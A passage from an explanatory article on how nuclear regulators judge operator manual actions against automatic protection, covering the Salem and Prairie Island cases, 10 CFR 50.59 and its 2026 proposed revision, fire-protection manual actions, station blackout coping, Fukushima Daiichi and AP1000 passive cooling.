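| B | 17, 19, 20, 22, 36 | 22.8 | 46 | Fails |

All five crews in test B would have saved the plant, but the last had only eight minutes to spare. The licensee would have to either improve the procedure, the controls or the training and test again, or give up the claim.

Some of the objections to response-time data don't apply to these tests, because crews have to complete the whole action correctly on their own plant's controls. The tests still can't measure a small chance of failure. If five crews all succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level, and after 24 successes it could still be 12%. The case that crews will act in time therefore depends heavily on the margin and the earlier analysis, and the scenarios have to include realistic complications. A licensee can also test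 too little, as happened at the Salem plant in New Jersey.

The fourth stage continues as long as the licensee relies on the action. The licensee monitors whether crews can still perform the action in time, for example by including it in regular simulator training, and checks that later changes to equipment, procedures or staffing have not used up the margin.

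## Replacing an automatic action with a manual one in an operating plant

The division of work between equipment and operators can change after a plant is licensed. Owners sometimes discover that a system does not perform as the safety analysis assumes. Rebuilding it may take months, while a new operator instruction can be added to a procedure within days. In October 1997 the NRC warned licensees that more of them were crediting operators in place of automatic equipment or changing the response times in their safety analyses. They often did this without adequately considering whether operators could do the job.

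### Prairie Island

If an earthquake struck, the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota would rely on an emergency intake line, built to survive the shaking, to bring river water to its safety-related cooling pumps. In June 1995 the licensee realised that nobody had checked the flow through this line at low river levels. It tested the line in November, and the flow fell short of the design figure even with the river at its normal level.

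The licensee decided to use less water by having operators shut off cooling to equipment the plant could do without. Because this would take time, the licensee assumed that the ordinary intake canal would keep supplying water for at least an hour after the earthquake, although the canal was not built to withstand one. It also assumed that the river would not drop to its low level during that hour.

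An hour is twice the usual European grace period, but it came from an assumption the licensee had introduced to make the operator action possible. The NRC objected that the safety analysis had never evaluated the canal for this purpose. It added that operators could forget to isolate something or take a wrong action, causing a failure that nobody had analysed. It concluded that the licensee had changed the design basis without approval, and took enforcement action.

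### Salem 2

The problem at Salem 2 in New Jersey was switching the emergency pumps from their supply tank to the water on the containment floor late in a pipe-break accident. In 1989 the NRC approved a semi-automatic switchover that kept water flowing to the core throughout. The most important valves moved automatically, but operators still had to perform more than ten actions.

The crew's time ran from a low-level alarm on the tank to a second, lower alarm, when the procedures required operators to stop every emergency pump still drawing from the tank to prevent damage to the pumps. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-60* (1997) describes how this margin disappeared. In 1995 and 1996 the licensee found that the containment spray pumps drained the tank faster than it had assumed, and that a different equipment failure would make the accident worse. It also had to allow for uncertain action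 times and for "three-point" communication, in which an operator repeats each order and the supervisor confirms it. This prevents misunderstandings, but at ten seconds an order it would add nearly two minutes to ten actions.

| Accident | Second alarm (minutes after the first) | Time allotted to the crew (minutes) | Time without emergency flow (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pipe break | 10.0 | 11.8 | 1.8 |
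| Break in the line from a pressurised water tank | 7.9 | 12.9 | 5.0 |

The licensee accepted the interruption because its calculations showed that water would still cover the core during these gaps. It gave the crew the extra minutes and changed the emergency procedures in March 1996, and it decided that it did not need the NRC's approval. The other 1997 notice gives 11.3 minutes for the small break, but either figure is longer than the ten minutes before the pumps had to stop.

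NRC inspectors found the change in spring 1997 and disagreed with it. Operators now had to stop pumps during an accident and restart them shortly afterwards, which pump makers advise against and which the 1989 design was supposed to avoid. The NRC also thought the interruption might uncover the fuel and let it heat up again.

The crew tests had left out the hardest case, in which the valve between the tank and the low-pressure pumps failed to close automatically. Operators then had extra steps to perform, but nobody timed them because the plant's simulator could not reproduce the failure. The licensee needed evidence of how quickly crews could act in this case. Its analysis also ignored operator errors that could slow the switchover.

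The licensee eventually revised the procedure so that the flow did not stop, then verified on the simulator that every crew could finish well within the time allowed.

European grace periods would not have prevented this problem. The switchover comes well into the accident, and under ONR's approach the 30-minute grace period does not restart for a later task. Protection at that stage depends on the analysis of the task itself, which was the weak part at Salem.

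### What the NRC reviews

A licensee that wants to credit a new operator action, or change an existing one, has to give the NRC enough detail to judge it. According to the 1997 notice, the agency's reviews typically cover nine matters:

1. the specific actions that operators must take;
2. harsh conditions they may face, such as heat or radiation;
3. the routes they take to the equipment and back;
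4. the written procedures;
5. the training and qualifications they need;
6. any extra people or equipment;
7. the information that tells the control room an action is necessary and confirms that it has worked;
8. whether operators can recover from credible errors, and how long that takes;
9. how much the action matters to the plant's overall risk.

The eighth item requires the licensee to consider the time needed to notice and correct a mistake, as well as the normal completion time. Suppose an action normally takes eight minutes and the plant allows 12. If an operator could open the wrong valve and need six minutes to notice and correct it, the crew could take 14 minutes. The licensee would then have to make the mistake less likely or easier to correct, or find more time.

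### Why a person can't usually stand in for automatic protection

Regulators are strictest about safety limits, which restrict quantities such as reactor pressure to protect the fuel and the cooling system from serious damage. In guidance that the notice quotes, the NRC says operator action "cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection".

This guidance concerns equipment that a plant's licence requires to be "operable", meaning able to do its safety job. If the equipment isn't operable, the licensee normally has a limited time to fix it before having to shut down the reactor. A licensee could try to avoid the shutdown by arguing that an operator will do the equipment's job by hand. The NRC does not accept this argument where the automatic action protects a safety limit, though operators may still act to put the plant in a safe condition. For other automatic actions, the NRC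 may accept the argument but expects that it will rarely succeed.

The quoted passage gives no detailed reasons, but one is that automatic equipment is fast and reliable early in an accident, as discussed earlier. Another is that an operator who replaces the automatic system can no longer back it up, so the plant loses a layer of protection even if the operator is very reliable.

The NRC also treats manual substitutes as temporary. Its inspector guidance, *Resolution of Degraded and Nonconforming Conditions* (1997), requires a licensee to correct a fault quickly if it has relied on operator action to declare the equipment operable. For safety equipment in general, the licensee must explicitly justify a repair that will extend beyond the next refuelling outage. The substitute may also need its own review, because closing a valve to stop a leak, for example, may reduce the flow to another system.

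### From the "unreviewed safety question" to 10 CFR 50.59 today

The NRC could not review every small change to a plant in advance, so 10 CFR 50.59 sets out which changes need a licence amendment first. The licensee applies the criteria itself, as Salem's licensee did.

In 1997, a plant change needed NRC approval if it involved an "unreviewed safety question", meaning that it might increase the probability or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction, create a new type of either, or reduce a margin of safety. Because the wording covered any possible increase, even a trivial one could require approval. Licensees also applied the test inconsistently. The staff proposed dropping the term and allowing minimal increases without approval (NRC 1999), and the Commission adopted a new rule in October 1999.

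*Changes, tests, and experiments*, in the current eCFR, lists eight criteria, and the licensee needs a license amendment if a change meets any of them. The table groups the criteria beside the old test.

| 1997 | Now |
|---|---|
| May increase the probability of an accident or malfunction | More than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident or the likelihood of a malfunction (two criteria) |
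| May increase the consequences of either | More than a minimal increase in the consequences of either (two criteria) |
| May create an accident or malfunction of a different type | Could create an accident of a different type, or a malfunction with a different result (two criteria) |
| Reduces a margin of safety behind the plant's technical specifications | Exceeds or alters a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material |
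| No separate test | Departs from the method of analysis in the safety report |

Any change to the technical specifications, the detailed operating limits attached to the licence, also needs an amendment. The regulation now explicitly covers procedures that contain "assumed operator actions and response times", if the safety report describes them. A licensee that wants to give operators 10 minutes instead of 15 must therefore check the change against the criteria, even if no equipment changes.

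A change that needs approval is not necessarily unsafe, and some extra manual steps do not need approval. For example, under the old test, the NRC agreed that one licensee could add operator actions to a system that takes samples after an accident. The system did not help control the accident, and the plant had other ways to get samples, so a mistake would have had little effect.

Salem's change would probably still need approval under the current wording. Stopping and restarting the pumps made them more likely to fail, and a failed restart would leave the core without emergency flow when the approved design would have maintained it. But "minimal" is more open to dispute than the old wording, and the regulation does not define it. The licensee must keep a written evaluation of each change it makes without approval and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. If the licensee wrongly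 decides that a change doesn't need approval, the change may therefore be in use long before the NRC learns of it.

### The 2026 proposal

The NRC last amended 10 CFR 50.59 in December 2024, according to the eCFR text current to 9 July 2026. On 1 July 2026, the agency proposed two significant changes to the rule in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*.

First, licensees could use figures from a probabilistic safety analysis to show that any increase in accident frequency or malfunction likelihood is no more than minimal. These figures would include the yearly chance of core damage and of a large early release of radioactivity. The licensee's model would have to cover the proposed change fully, and the NRC would need to have already accepted it for another application. The change would also have to preserve safety margins and defence in depth (several independent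 layers of protection). The other six criteria would still apply, and licensees could keep using the present method.

The calculated increase in risk from replacing an automatic action with a manual one would depend heavily on the estimate of human error. Suppose an accident that needs a certain pump happens once in 10,000 years, and nothing else can prevent core damage. The pump's automatic start fails once in 10,000 attempts. Replacing the automatic start with an operator who fails once in 100 attempts would add about one in a million per year to the chance of core damage. If the analyst assumed that the operator fails once in 1,000 attempts, the increase would be about one in 11 million per year. Simulator tests with a few dozen crews are too small to distinguish these two failure rates. Risk models can reveal weaknesses that traditional analysis misses, as the NRC argues, but a precise-looking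 result may still rest on a weak estimate of what operators will do.

The second change concerns methods of analysis. At present, a licensee usually needs approval to switch to a new method unless the NRC has already approved it for that use. Under the proposal, the NRC could instead approve a licensee's program for testing its models and measuring their uncertainty, and the licensee could then change methods within that program. With a more realistic model, a licensee might calculate that a plant heats up more slowly and that operators have more time to act. Changing a credited action based on that result would still have to meet the other criteria.

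The public could comment until 31 August. ANS's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gave December as the expected date of the final rule. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh as aiming for Commission review around the end of the year or early in 2027. The rule was still pending in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor rule completed under the president's 2025 order to reform the agency.

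### What forcing more automation would have bought

The change rule applies when a plant replaces an automatic action with a manual one, but it does not require older plants to automate actions that were always manual. The NRC considered requiring them to do so under Generic Issue B-17, the safety issue discussed earlier with ANS-58.8. One of the actions it considered automating was the switchover that later caused trouble at Salem.

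The 1982 estimate expressed the benefit in man-rem, the sum of the radiation doses of everyone exposed. If a thousand people each receive a tenth of a rem, the total is 100 man-rem. The NRC estimated the total accident risk from all plants over their remaining lives at 280,000 man-rem and attributed 40% of it, or 112,000 man-rem, to operator error. It divided the operator-error share equally between the early and later parts of an accident.

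With the failure rates given earlier (1 in 10,000 for automatic controls, and 1 in 100 early and 1 in 1,000 later for operators), the published results match the following multiplication:

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from operator error (man-rem) | 56,000 | 56,000 |
| Share of actions that operators perform | 10% | 50% |
| Share of those actions that plants would automate | 50% | 20% |
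| Reduction in failures after automation | 99% | 90% |
| Risk avoided (man-rem) | 2,800 | 5,000 |

Automation would avoid a total of 7,800 man-rem, or about one core melt every 18,000 years across 143 plants. It would cost $72 million: $53.7 million for equipment and installation, $14.3 million for design work and $4 million for the NRC's own research and reviews. That is about $9,200 per man-rem avoided. The NRC commonly valued an avoided man-rem at around $1,000 at the time, so automation looked expensive on these figures.

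The calculation multiplies the risk from operator error by the share of actions that operators perform, which is questionable. This step makes sense if operator errors are spread across all actions, including cases where a crew interferes with automatic equipment, as at Three Mile Island. But if the errors come mainly from manual actions, it counts the operators' share twice. Without this step, the benefit would be about 37,800 man-rem and the cost about $1,900 per man-rem.

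The NRC allowed for an error by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. Even a factor of 10 gives a range of $920 to $92,000 per man-rem, which includes both a good investment and a very poor one.

The agency closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, citing the improvements in training, simulators and emergency procedures described earlier. The new procedures were based on symptoms, so an operator who sees the pressure and water level falling can respond without first deciding which pipe has broken, and a wrong diagnosis does less harm. The agency also noted that every plant had completed an Individual Plant Examination, a study of its own accident risks.

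These are good reasons, particularly the symptom-based procedures, to expect fewer operator errors than in 1982. The plant examinations are a weaker reason, because a licensee can identify a risky action and still handle it badly. Salem's examination had ranked the switchover among the plant's most risk-significant operator actions, yet the licensee's 1996 change made it harder.

### Sending people instead of building fire barriers

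The largest dispute over manual substitutes concerned fire. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the material around some cables. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them safety-related. Operators kept the reactors cool by improvising with manual controls and temporary wiring.

One fire can disable both sets of a plant's safety equipment if their cables run through the same area. In 1980 the NRC adopted rules that gave plants three main ways to protect one set:

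- a barrier that can withstand fire for three hours;
- a one-hour barrier, with fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or similar equipment;
- at least 20 feet of space free of combustible material, also with detectors and automatic suppression.

Many plants protected cables with a fire barrier material called Thermo-Lag, which failed fire tests, and the NRC declared these barriers inoperable in 1992. Inspections from 2000 onwards found that a number of plants had not fixed the problem. They planned instead to let the cables burn and send people to work valves and circuit breakers by hand. NIRS, which campaigns against nuclear power, said in its *Comments of Nuclear Information and Resource Service on Fire Protection Program* (2005) that the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina relied on more than 100 such actions without approval.

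In March 2005 the NRC proposed to accept manual actions as another option if they met criteria it called "realistically conservative" (NRC, 2005). The agency had already approved some simple actions through individual exemptions, but it feared that enforcing the old rule would bring many new requests and take staff away from more important safety work.

NIRS argued that a manual action is not comparable to a fire barrier. Laboratories test barriers in a furnace under standard conditions, but nobody can test a crew against the smoke, heat, fear and confusion of a real fire. A barrier also works from the moment the fire starts, whereas a person can act only after someone has detected the fire and worked out what it threatens. Because the plants wanted manual actions instead of barriers, the change would remove a layer of protection. The group also objected that the public would lose the chance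 to challenge individual exemptions.

NIRS's comments quote internal e-mails in which NRC staff expressed some of the same doubts. One former operator on the staff believed that plants might be counting on actions that not every operator could complete in the assumed time. Staff who compared the proposal with the German fire code found that the code did not include manual actions among its accepted alternatives to physical separation. NIRS chose these quotations to support its case, but they show that the proposal was controversial inside the agency.

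The comparison with barriers is less one-sided than NIRS suggested, because barriers can fail too. NIRS reported that another product, sold as a one-hour barrier, had failed after 15 minutes in tests in April 2005. Operators also saved the reactors at Browns Ferry, but investigators of that fire still recommended better separation, barriers and sprinklers. Their recommendation makes sense, because one crew's successful improvisation is little evidence that other crews would succeed.

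The NRC withdrew the proposed rule in 2006 after concluding from the comments that it would do little to reduce exemption requests. The 1980 requirements stayed in force, so an older plant generally needs an exemption to replace one of the three protections with a manual action. Plants took years to correct the existing problems. NRC's *Related Documents About Post-Fire Operator Manual Actions* lists an October 2008 letter to the industry about the status of this work.

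### Feasible and reliable

The NRC kept working on the criteria and published them as guidance in NUREG-1852, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (Kolaczkowski, 2007). The guidance sets two tests. An action is feasible if people can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so dependably even when conditions vary. The guidance covers actions outside the control room that bring the reactor to a hot shutdown and keep it there, but not repairs.

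It also distinguishes preventive from reactive actions. In a preventive action, the crew enters the fire procedure and immediately sends someone to, for example, cut the power to a valve before a damaged cable can open it. In a reactive action, the crew responds only after the valve opens. Reactive actions avoid unnecessary work but require the crew to notice and diagnose the change, possibly with instruments that the fire has damaged.

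An action can pass the first test and fail the second. In an invented example, someone has to open a circuit breaker within 30 minutes of the start of a fire.

| Step | Good conditions (minutes) | Difficult conditions (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| A smoke detector sounds | 2 | 5 |
| The crew confirms the fire and enters the procedure | 4 | 6 |
| A supervisor briefs a technician | 3 | 4 |
| The technician reaches the breaker | 6 | 12 |
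| The technician opens it and reports back | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 32 |

The action is feasible, with 12 minutes to spare in good conditions, but it isn't reliable because a blocked corridor and a slow start would together make the technician late. The licensee could store breathing equipment nearby, find a second route or install a switch somewhere safer. If none of these saved enough time, the licensee would have to protect the cable.

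The difficult case also supports NIRS's objection about when the clock starts. Counted from the alarm, the work takes 27 minutes and appears to meet the limit, but the fire has already been burning for five minutes when the alarm sounds. A plant can account for this by also estimating the detection time. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's evaluation under NUREG-1852, includes an estimate of how quickly its smoke detectors respond, along with photographs of the equipment operators must use and plans of the fire areas.

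## Coping for hours without power: station blackout and Fukushima

The time limits discussed so far mostly run from seconds to about an hour, and most of them assume that the plant still has electricity. Its larger pumps and fans run on alternating current (AC) from the grid or, if the grid fails, from the plant's own diesel generators. If both fail, the plant is in a station blackout and has only its batteries, which power instruments and controls, and whatever cooling works without AC power. The crew may have hours to respond but must do much of the work by hand.

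American regulators took up the problem partly because emergency generators were unreliable. NRC's *Item A-44* mentions many reports of diesel generators failing to start and run at operating plants. In June 1988 the NRC adopted 10 CFR 50.63, which requires every reactor cooled by ordinary water to withstand a blackout for a specified period, called the required coping time, and then recover.

### How long a plant must cope

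eCFR's *Loss of all alternating current power* requires the licensee to base the coping time on four factors: how many backup generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the site is likely to lose outside power, and how long it would probably take to get it back. The rule doesn't set a number of hours, but the NRC's regulatory guide on station blackout offers one accepted method, which gives times between 2 and 16 hours. Electricity Forum's *Long outages pose risk to U.S. reactors*, an article on a training company's website, puts the coping time of many American plants at four to eight hours.

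An example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. Suppose a site loses outside power once every 25 years, and any one generator can keep the reactor safe. Of these outages, 15% last more than four hours and 5% last more than eight.

| Generators | Any blackout | Blackout longer than 4 hours | Blackout longer than 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, each failing 1 time in 20 | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 67,000 years | Once in 200,000 years |
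| Two, each failing 1 time in 40 | Once in 40,000 years | Once in 270,000 years | Once in 800,000 years |
| Three, each failing 1 time in 20 | Once in 200,000 years | Once in 1.3 million years | Once in 4 million years |

If the regulator wants a blackout to outlast the coping time less often than once in 100,000 years, four hours is too short for the first plant, but eight is enough. The second plant needs only four hours because its generators are more reliable.

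These figures assume that the grid and the generators fail independently. If a flood expected once in 10,000 years would disable the power lines and all the generators, and leave the site without power for days, that flood alone would cause long blackouts at 20 times the first plant's eight-hour figure. Extending the coping time to 16 hours would hardly help.

A licensee can also install a separate AC power source, such as a gas turbine. If tests show that it can power the shutdown equipment within 10 minutes, the eCFR requires no coping analysis. Otherwise, the licensee must show that the plant can withstand the blackout until the source is running.

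### What runs out first

Many reactors have a pump driven by steam from the reactor's decay heat. It can run without AC power, but it needs water and usually a battery to control it. By the decay heat formula used earlier, a 3,000-megawatt reactor boils off about 190 tonnes of water in the first four hours and 320 tonnes in the first eight.

Without fans, the pump room and electronics cabinets can also heat up until equipment fails or shuts itself off, so crews may have to open doors. Many valves need compressed air (instrument air), and the compressors stop in a blackout. Small tanks hold enough air to move a valve a few times, and then somebody has to connect gas bottles or turn a handwheel. The coping analysis has to check all of these systems and supplies, because the plant can cope only until it loses the first essential one.

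Crews can extend battery life by load shedding, which means disconnecting equipment they can do without. In an invented example, a battery can deliver 1,600 ampere-hours, and the equipment draws 400 amperes. Shedding reduces this to 150 amperes. If the crew finishes shedding after s hours, the battery lasts for

t = s + (1,600 − 400s) / 150 hours

| Crew finishes shedding loads | Battery lasts |
|---|---|
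| After 30 minutes | 9.8 hours |
| After 1 hour | 9.0 hours |
| After 2 hours | 7.3 hours |
| After 3 hours | 5.7 hours |
| Never | 4.0 hours |

Every hour of delay in disconnecting equipment shortens battery life by an hour and 40 minutes. The crew must finish within 96 minutes for the battery to last eight hours. A plant with an eight-hour coping time may therefore have a grace period of less than 96 minutes, because its safety depends on the crew opening the right circuit breakers by then. The crew must also avoid disconnecting the instruments it will need later. Real calculations have to allow for age and cold, which reduce a battery's capacity, and for the voltage falling too low before the battery is empty.

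### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. Units 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi were running and shut down automatically. The other three were already offline for maintenance. The earthquake cut the outside power lines, and the diesel generators started as designed. A tsunami then flooded the site. NRC (2019) puts its height at more than 14 metres, over twice what the plant's defences allowed for.

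Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, and official investigators later reconstructed the sequence:

| Time | Unit | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 14:46 | 1, 2, 3 | The earthquake strikes and the reactors trip |
| 14:52 | 1 | Two isolation condensers start automatically |
| 15:03 | 1 | Operators stop them because the reactor is cooling too fast, then use one of them intermittently |
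| 15:37 to 15:41 | 1, 2, 3 | The tsunami cuts all AC power, and Units 1 and 2 also lose their batteries |
| 15:39 | 2 | Operators restart a steam-driven pump just before they lose power |
| 16:03 | 3 | Operators start a steam-driven pump |
| About 19:00 | 1 | Core damage begins |
| 12 March, 11:36 | 3 | The steam-driven pump stops, and a larger one starts automatically an hour later |
| 15:36 | 1 | Hydrogen explodes in the reactor building |
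| 13 March, 02:42 | 3 | Operators stop the larger pump |
| About 09:25 | 3 | Fire engines start pumping water into the reactor |
| 14 March, 11:01 | 3 | Hydrogen explodes in the reactor building |
| About 13:25 | 2 | Operators conclude that the steam-driven pump has failed |
| About 20:00 | 2 | Fire engines start pumping seawater into the reactor |

Unit 1 had the simplest cooling system, an isolation condenser, in which steam from the reactor condenses in pipes running through a tank of water and gravity returns it to the reactor. The system needs no pump, but its valves have to be open. The operators had been opening and closing one valve to limit how fast the reactor cooled, and it happened to be closed when the tsunami hit. The loss of battery power also triggered a signal to close other valves on the line, a precaution meant for a broken pipe.

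The control panel was dark, so the crew couldn't see the valve positions or the reactor's pressure and water level. At 18:18 a few indicator lights came back, and operators opened the valves. They saw little steam coming from the condenser, feared that its tank was running dry, and closed a valve seven minutes later. Managers in the site's emergency centre didn't learn of this and still believed the condenser was working. At 21:19, more than two hours after core damage began, workers got a level gauge running on temporary batteries. It showed water above the top of the fuel, but the reading was wrong, probably because heat had boiled away water inside the gauge's piping.

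Unit 2 was luckier because operators restarted its pump about two minutes before the power failed. The pump had stopped automatically because the water level was high. After the restart, it ran for almost three days with no working controls. For the first several hours the crew didn't know whether it was running, and workers had to go into the reactor building to find out.

At Unit 3 the batteries were higher up and survived. The crew shed loads and adjusted the first pump so that it wouldn't repeatedly stop and restart, which would have drained the batteries faster. Operators later shut off the second pump because they feared it would break, and planned to switch to a diesel fire pump. But the fire pump could work only at low pressure, and the batteries had too little power left to open the relief valves. The reactor got no water for nearly seven hours.

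TEPCO initially estimated that core damage began about 4 hours after the earthquake at Unit 1, 42 hours at Unit 3 and 77 hours at Unit 2. It later moved the estimate for Unit 3 a few hours earlier. All three units relied on operators to start or maintain their cooling, but how much time this gained depended heavily on where the batteries were and what the crew happened to be doing when the tsunami hit.

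### The assumption that failed

Japan's design guide required plants to withstand only a short blackout, which regulators conventionally took to mean 30 minutes. According to its commentary, designers did not need to consider a long blackout, because workers could be expected to repair the power lines or the generators. At Fukushima, grid power did not reach Unit 2 until 20 March, nine days after the earthquake.

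Generator trucks got stuck on damaged and crowded roads. On the site, workers had to lay cables and hoses through debris in the dark and retreat during aftershocks and tsunami warnings. The explosion at Unit 1 damaged a power cable they had just connected, and the one at Unit 3 wrecked hoses and fire engines standing ready for Unit 2. The disaster that cut the power also made it much harder to restore, and a coping time based on ordinary outages does not account for this.

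One generator at Unit 6 survived because it was cooled by air rather than seawater and stood on higher ground. It supplied power to Units 5 and 6, where the fuel stayed intact.

### The American response: 10 CFR 50.155

In July 2011 an NRC task force found no imminent risk from American plants but recommended explicit requirements for events beyond the design basis. On 12 March 2012 the agency ordered licensees to prepare to cope without their installed AC power "for an indefinite period of time". About a week later, NRC's *Station Blackout* (2012) announced that the agency was also considering changes to the blackout rule. The NRC left that rule in place and turned the orders into a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.155, which took effect in September 2019.

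eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* requires licensees to assume that a natural disaster cuts off all AC power and normal access to the sea, river or lake that takes away the plant's heat. (For passive reactors, some of which need no AC power for three days, the wording refers to the normal heat sink.) Licensees need strategies for keeping the reactor and spent fuel pool cool and the containment working. They must be able to carry out these strategies across the whole site at once, so a site with three reactors can't plan to use one pump for whichever reactor needs it first.

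The 2012 order divided the response into three phases:

1. The crew uses installed equipment, such as steam-driven pumps and batteries.
2. Workers connect portable pumps and generators stored on the site.
3. Equipment and supplies arrive from elsewhere and keep the plant safe for as long as necessary.

For the third phase, the American industry keeps shared equipment at depots in Memphis and Phoenix and plans to deliver it within 24 hours. The rule sets no deadline for any phase. It requires only that the strategies work and that off-site help can sustain them indefinitely, or until the site no longer needs them.

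Licensees must also train the people involved and be able to read the water level in each spent fuel pool remotely until five years after its fuel was last in use. They may change how they meet the rule without NRC approval if they first show that they will still comply, and keep a record. The NRC estimated that the rule would cost about $110,000 per site, or $7.2 million in total. These figures exclude most spending on pumps, generators and storage buildings, because the earlier orders had already required those.

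### Showing that each step fits

The rule requires equipment with enough capacity but sets no test for how quickly people can deploy it. Licensees use NRC-endorsed guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. They list every action that has a time limit and compare the time available, taken from the coping analysis, with the time required. The guidance calls for the most realistic checks, such as timing workers as they go through the task, for actions in roughly the first six hours. Later actions need less detailed evidence.

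In another invented example, the plant with the 1,600 ampere-hour battery needs a portable generator to recharge it. The crew finishes shedding loads after one hour, so the battery lasts nine hours.

| Step | Planned (hours) | With heavy debris (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| The crew concludes that power won't return soon | 1 | 1 |
| Workers clear a route | 2 | 4.5 |
| They tow the generator into place | 0.5 | 1 |
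| They lay and connect the cables | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| They start the generator and begin charging | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 5.5 | 9.5 |

The plan has a margin of three and a half hours, but heavy debris would make the generator half an hour late. Without load shedding, the battery would run out after four hours, and the generator would be too late even on the planned schedule. The licensee can time the towing and the cable work fairly well on an ordinary day. Evidence for how long clearing the route would take is much harder to get, and in this example that step uses up most of the margin.

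The first step also requires the crew to decide that it faces a long blackout. It then has to disconnect equipment and take people off other work, whereas the usual response is to keep trying to start the generators. A clear trigger in the procedure, such as a fixed time without AC power, makes delay less likely.

### Relying on people in a damaged plant

Critics, including the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, have argued that the strategy depends too much on people. Workers may have to move heavy equipment through floodwater or wreckage in the dark, while some colleagues are injured or can't reach the site. NIRS made a similar objection to manual actions in fires.

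Supporters of portable equipment reply that a permanently installed generator may be faster, but a flood higher than its designers expected can disable it along with everything nearby. Licensees can store portable equipment in separate places and connect it at more than one point, so it can help in accidents that nobody specifically foresaw. The installed equipment is meant to give workers time to set up the portable equipment.

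Fukushima offers evidence both for and against relying on portable equipment. Fire engines eventually got water into all three reactors, but too late to save the cores. The radiation and hydrogen explosions that made the work dangerous came from damaged fuel, so workers who connect their pumps before the core is damaged should face better conditions, although they would still have to deal with debris, darkness and blocked roads. Portable equipment is therefore a good addition for the later hours but a poor substitute for installed cooling in the first few, since Unit 1 had only about four hours before core damage.

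A related dispute concerns how well licensees must protect the portable equipment. The rule requires reasonable protection against natural hazards as severe as those in the plant's design basis. NRC staff had drafted a stronger version that also covered newly calculated flood and earthquake hazards, but the commissioners voted three to two in January 2019 to remove that addition. The majority preferred to deal with the new hazards plant by plant. That may be adequate if the reviews are thorough, but the general rule still relies on the kind of estimate that proved far too low at Fukushima. According to the NRC's summary, the 2015 proposal would also have required an "integrated response capability" to coordinate the different sets of emergency guidelines, but the final rule omits it.

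### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Neither rule had changed by July 2026, according to the eCFR, but several proposals could affect how they work. NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) set expiry dates for regulations the agency considered outdated or redundant. It left out both blackout rules but proposed letting the rule on aircraft impacts lapse, partly because 50.155 offers another way to address such events. The two are not equivalent, because the aircraft rule requires designers of new reactors to keep the fuel cooled with less reliance on operators, while the corresponding part of 50.155 covers firefighting and other work that people do after the damage. NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) confirmed the package from 8 January except for one provision. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the aircraft rule separately, with a final publication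 date of 8 April.

The NRC's July 2026 licensing proposal, discussed earlier for its changes to 50.59, would define a "beyond design basis event" and sort accidents into categories by numerical thresholds. Its summary of major provisions lists no change to either blackout rule. The thresholds could still move an event out of the design basis, which would subject it to less demanding analysis. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance gives 26 February 2027 as the date for the final rule.

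A second proposal followed in September. It would grade earthquake design requirements by risk and make the licensing of control room staff more flexible, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The earthquake change could indirectly affect portable equipment, because the protection this equipment requires depends on the hazards in the design basis. If a new reactor qualified for a milder design earthquake, its licensee could store its emergency pumps and generators in less robust buildings.

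## Passive plants and the 72 hours without operator action

After Fukushima, American plants bought portable pumps and trained people to connect them in time. Designers of passive plants had already tried to remove the need for quick human action. A passive safety system runs on gravity, natural circulation or stored energy, such as compressed gas and batteries, without pumps or diesel generators. The best-known passive plant is Westinghouse's AP1000, a pressurised-water reactor that produces 3,400 megawatts of heat. Westinghouse claims that the plant can go 72 hours after a design-basis accident without operator action or AC power, compared with the usual European grace period of 30 minutes.

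### How the AP1000 cools itself

Suppose a storm cuts the plant off from the grid and the standby diesel generators fail, but no pipe has broken. The reactor trips, and its decay heat has to travel from the fuel to the outside air without pumps to move the water.

The first step is to remove heat through a heat exchanger, a bank of C-shaped tubes submerged in a large water tank inside the containment. Waters (2014) sent the NRC a description of this system in *Draft Responses and AP1000 DCD Mark-ups for Levy Condensate Return RAI Questions*. The pipe into the tubes is always open to the hot side of the reactor. Valves on the outlet stay shut in normal operation but open on a signal from the protection system or if they lose compressed air. Water in the tubes then cools, becomes denser and sinks back to the reactor, drawing hot water in behind it.

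The tank holds about 2,100 tonnes of water. The water takes about four hours to start boiling, according to Westinghouse's *Changes to Passive Core Cooling System Condensate Return* (2014), a presentation to the ACRS. This is consistent with the decay heat formula used earlier, which gives a release of about 0.48 terajoules in four hours, enough to warm the water by 54 °C.

Steam from the tank then fills the containment, a steel vessel inside a concrete building. The rising pressure triggers the release of water from a second tank on the building's roof, and gravity carries it down the outside of the steel. Air enters through openings in the concrete, rises past the wet steel and carries the evaporated water out at the top. Inside, the steam condenses on the cooled steel, and the water runs into a gutter that drains back into the first tank.

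| Time without AC power | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early in the accident | The reactor trips, and the heat exchanger's outlet valves open |
| About 4 hours | The tank inside the containment starts to boil |
| From then on | Steam condenses on the steel vessel, and most of the water returns to the tank |
| About 22 hours | Valves open automatically to depressurise the reactor, unless the crew has prevented it |
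| About 35 hours | The reactor's water cools to 216 °C, if the heat exchanger is still in use |
| 72 hours | The roof tank runs out, unless someone has refilled it |

### A choice for the crew before hour 22

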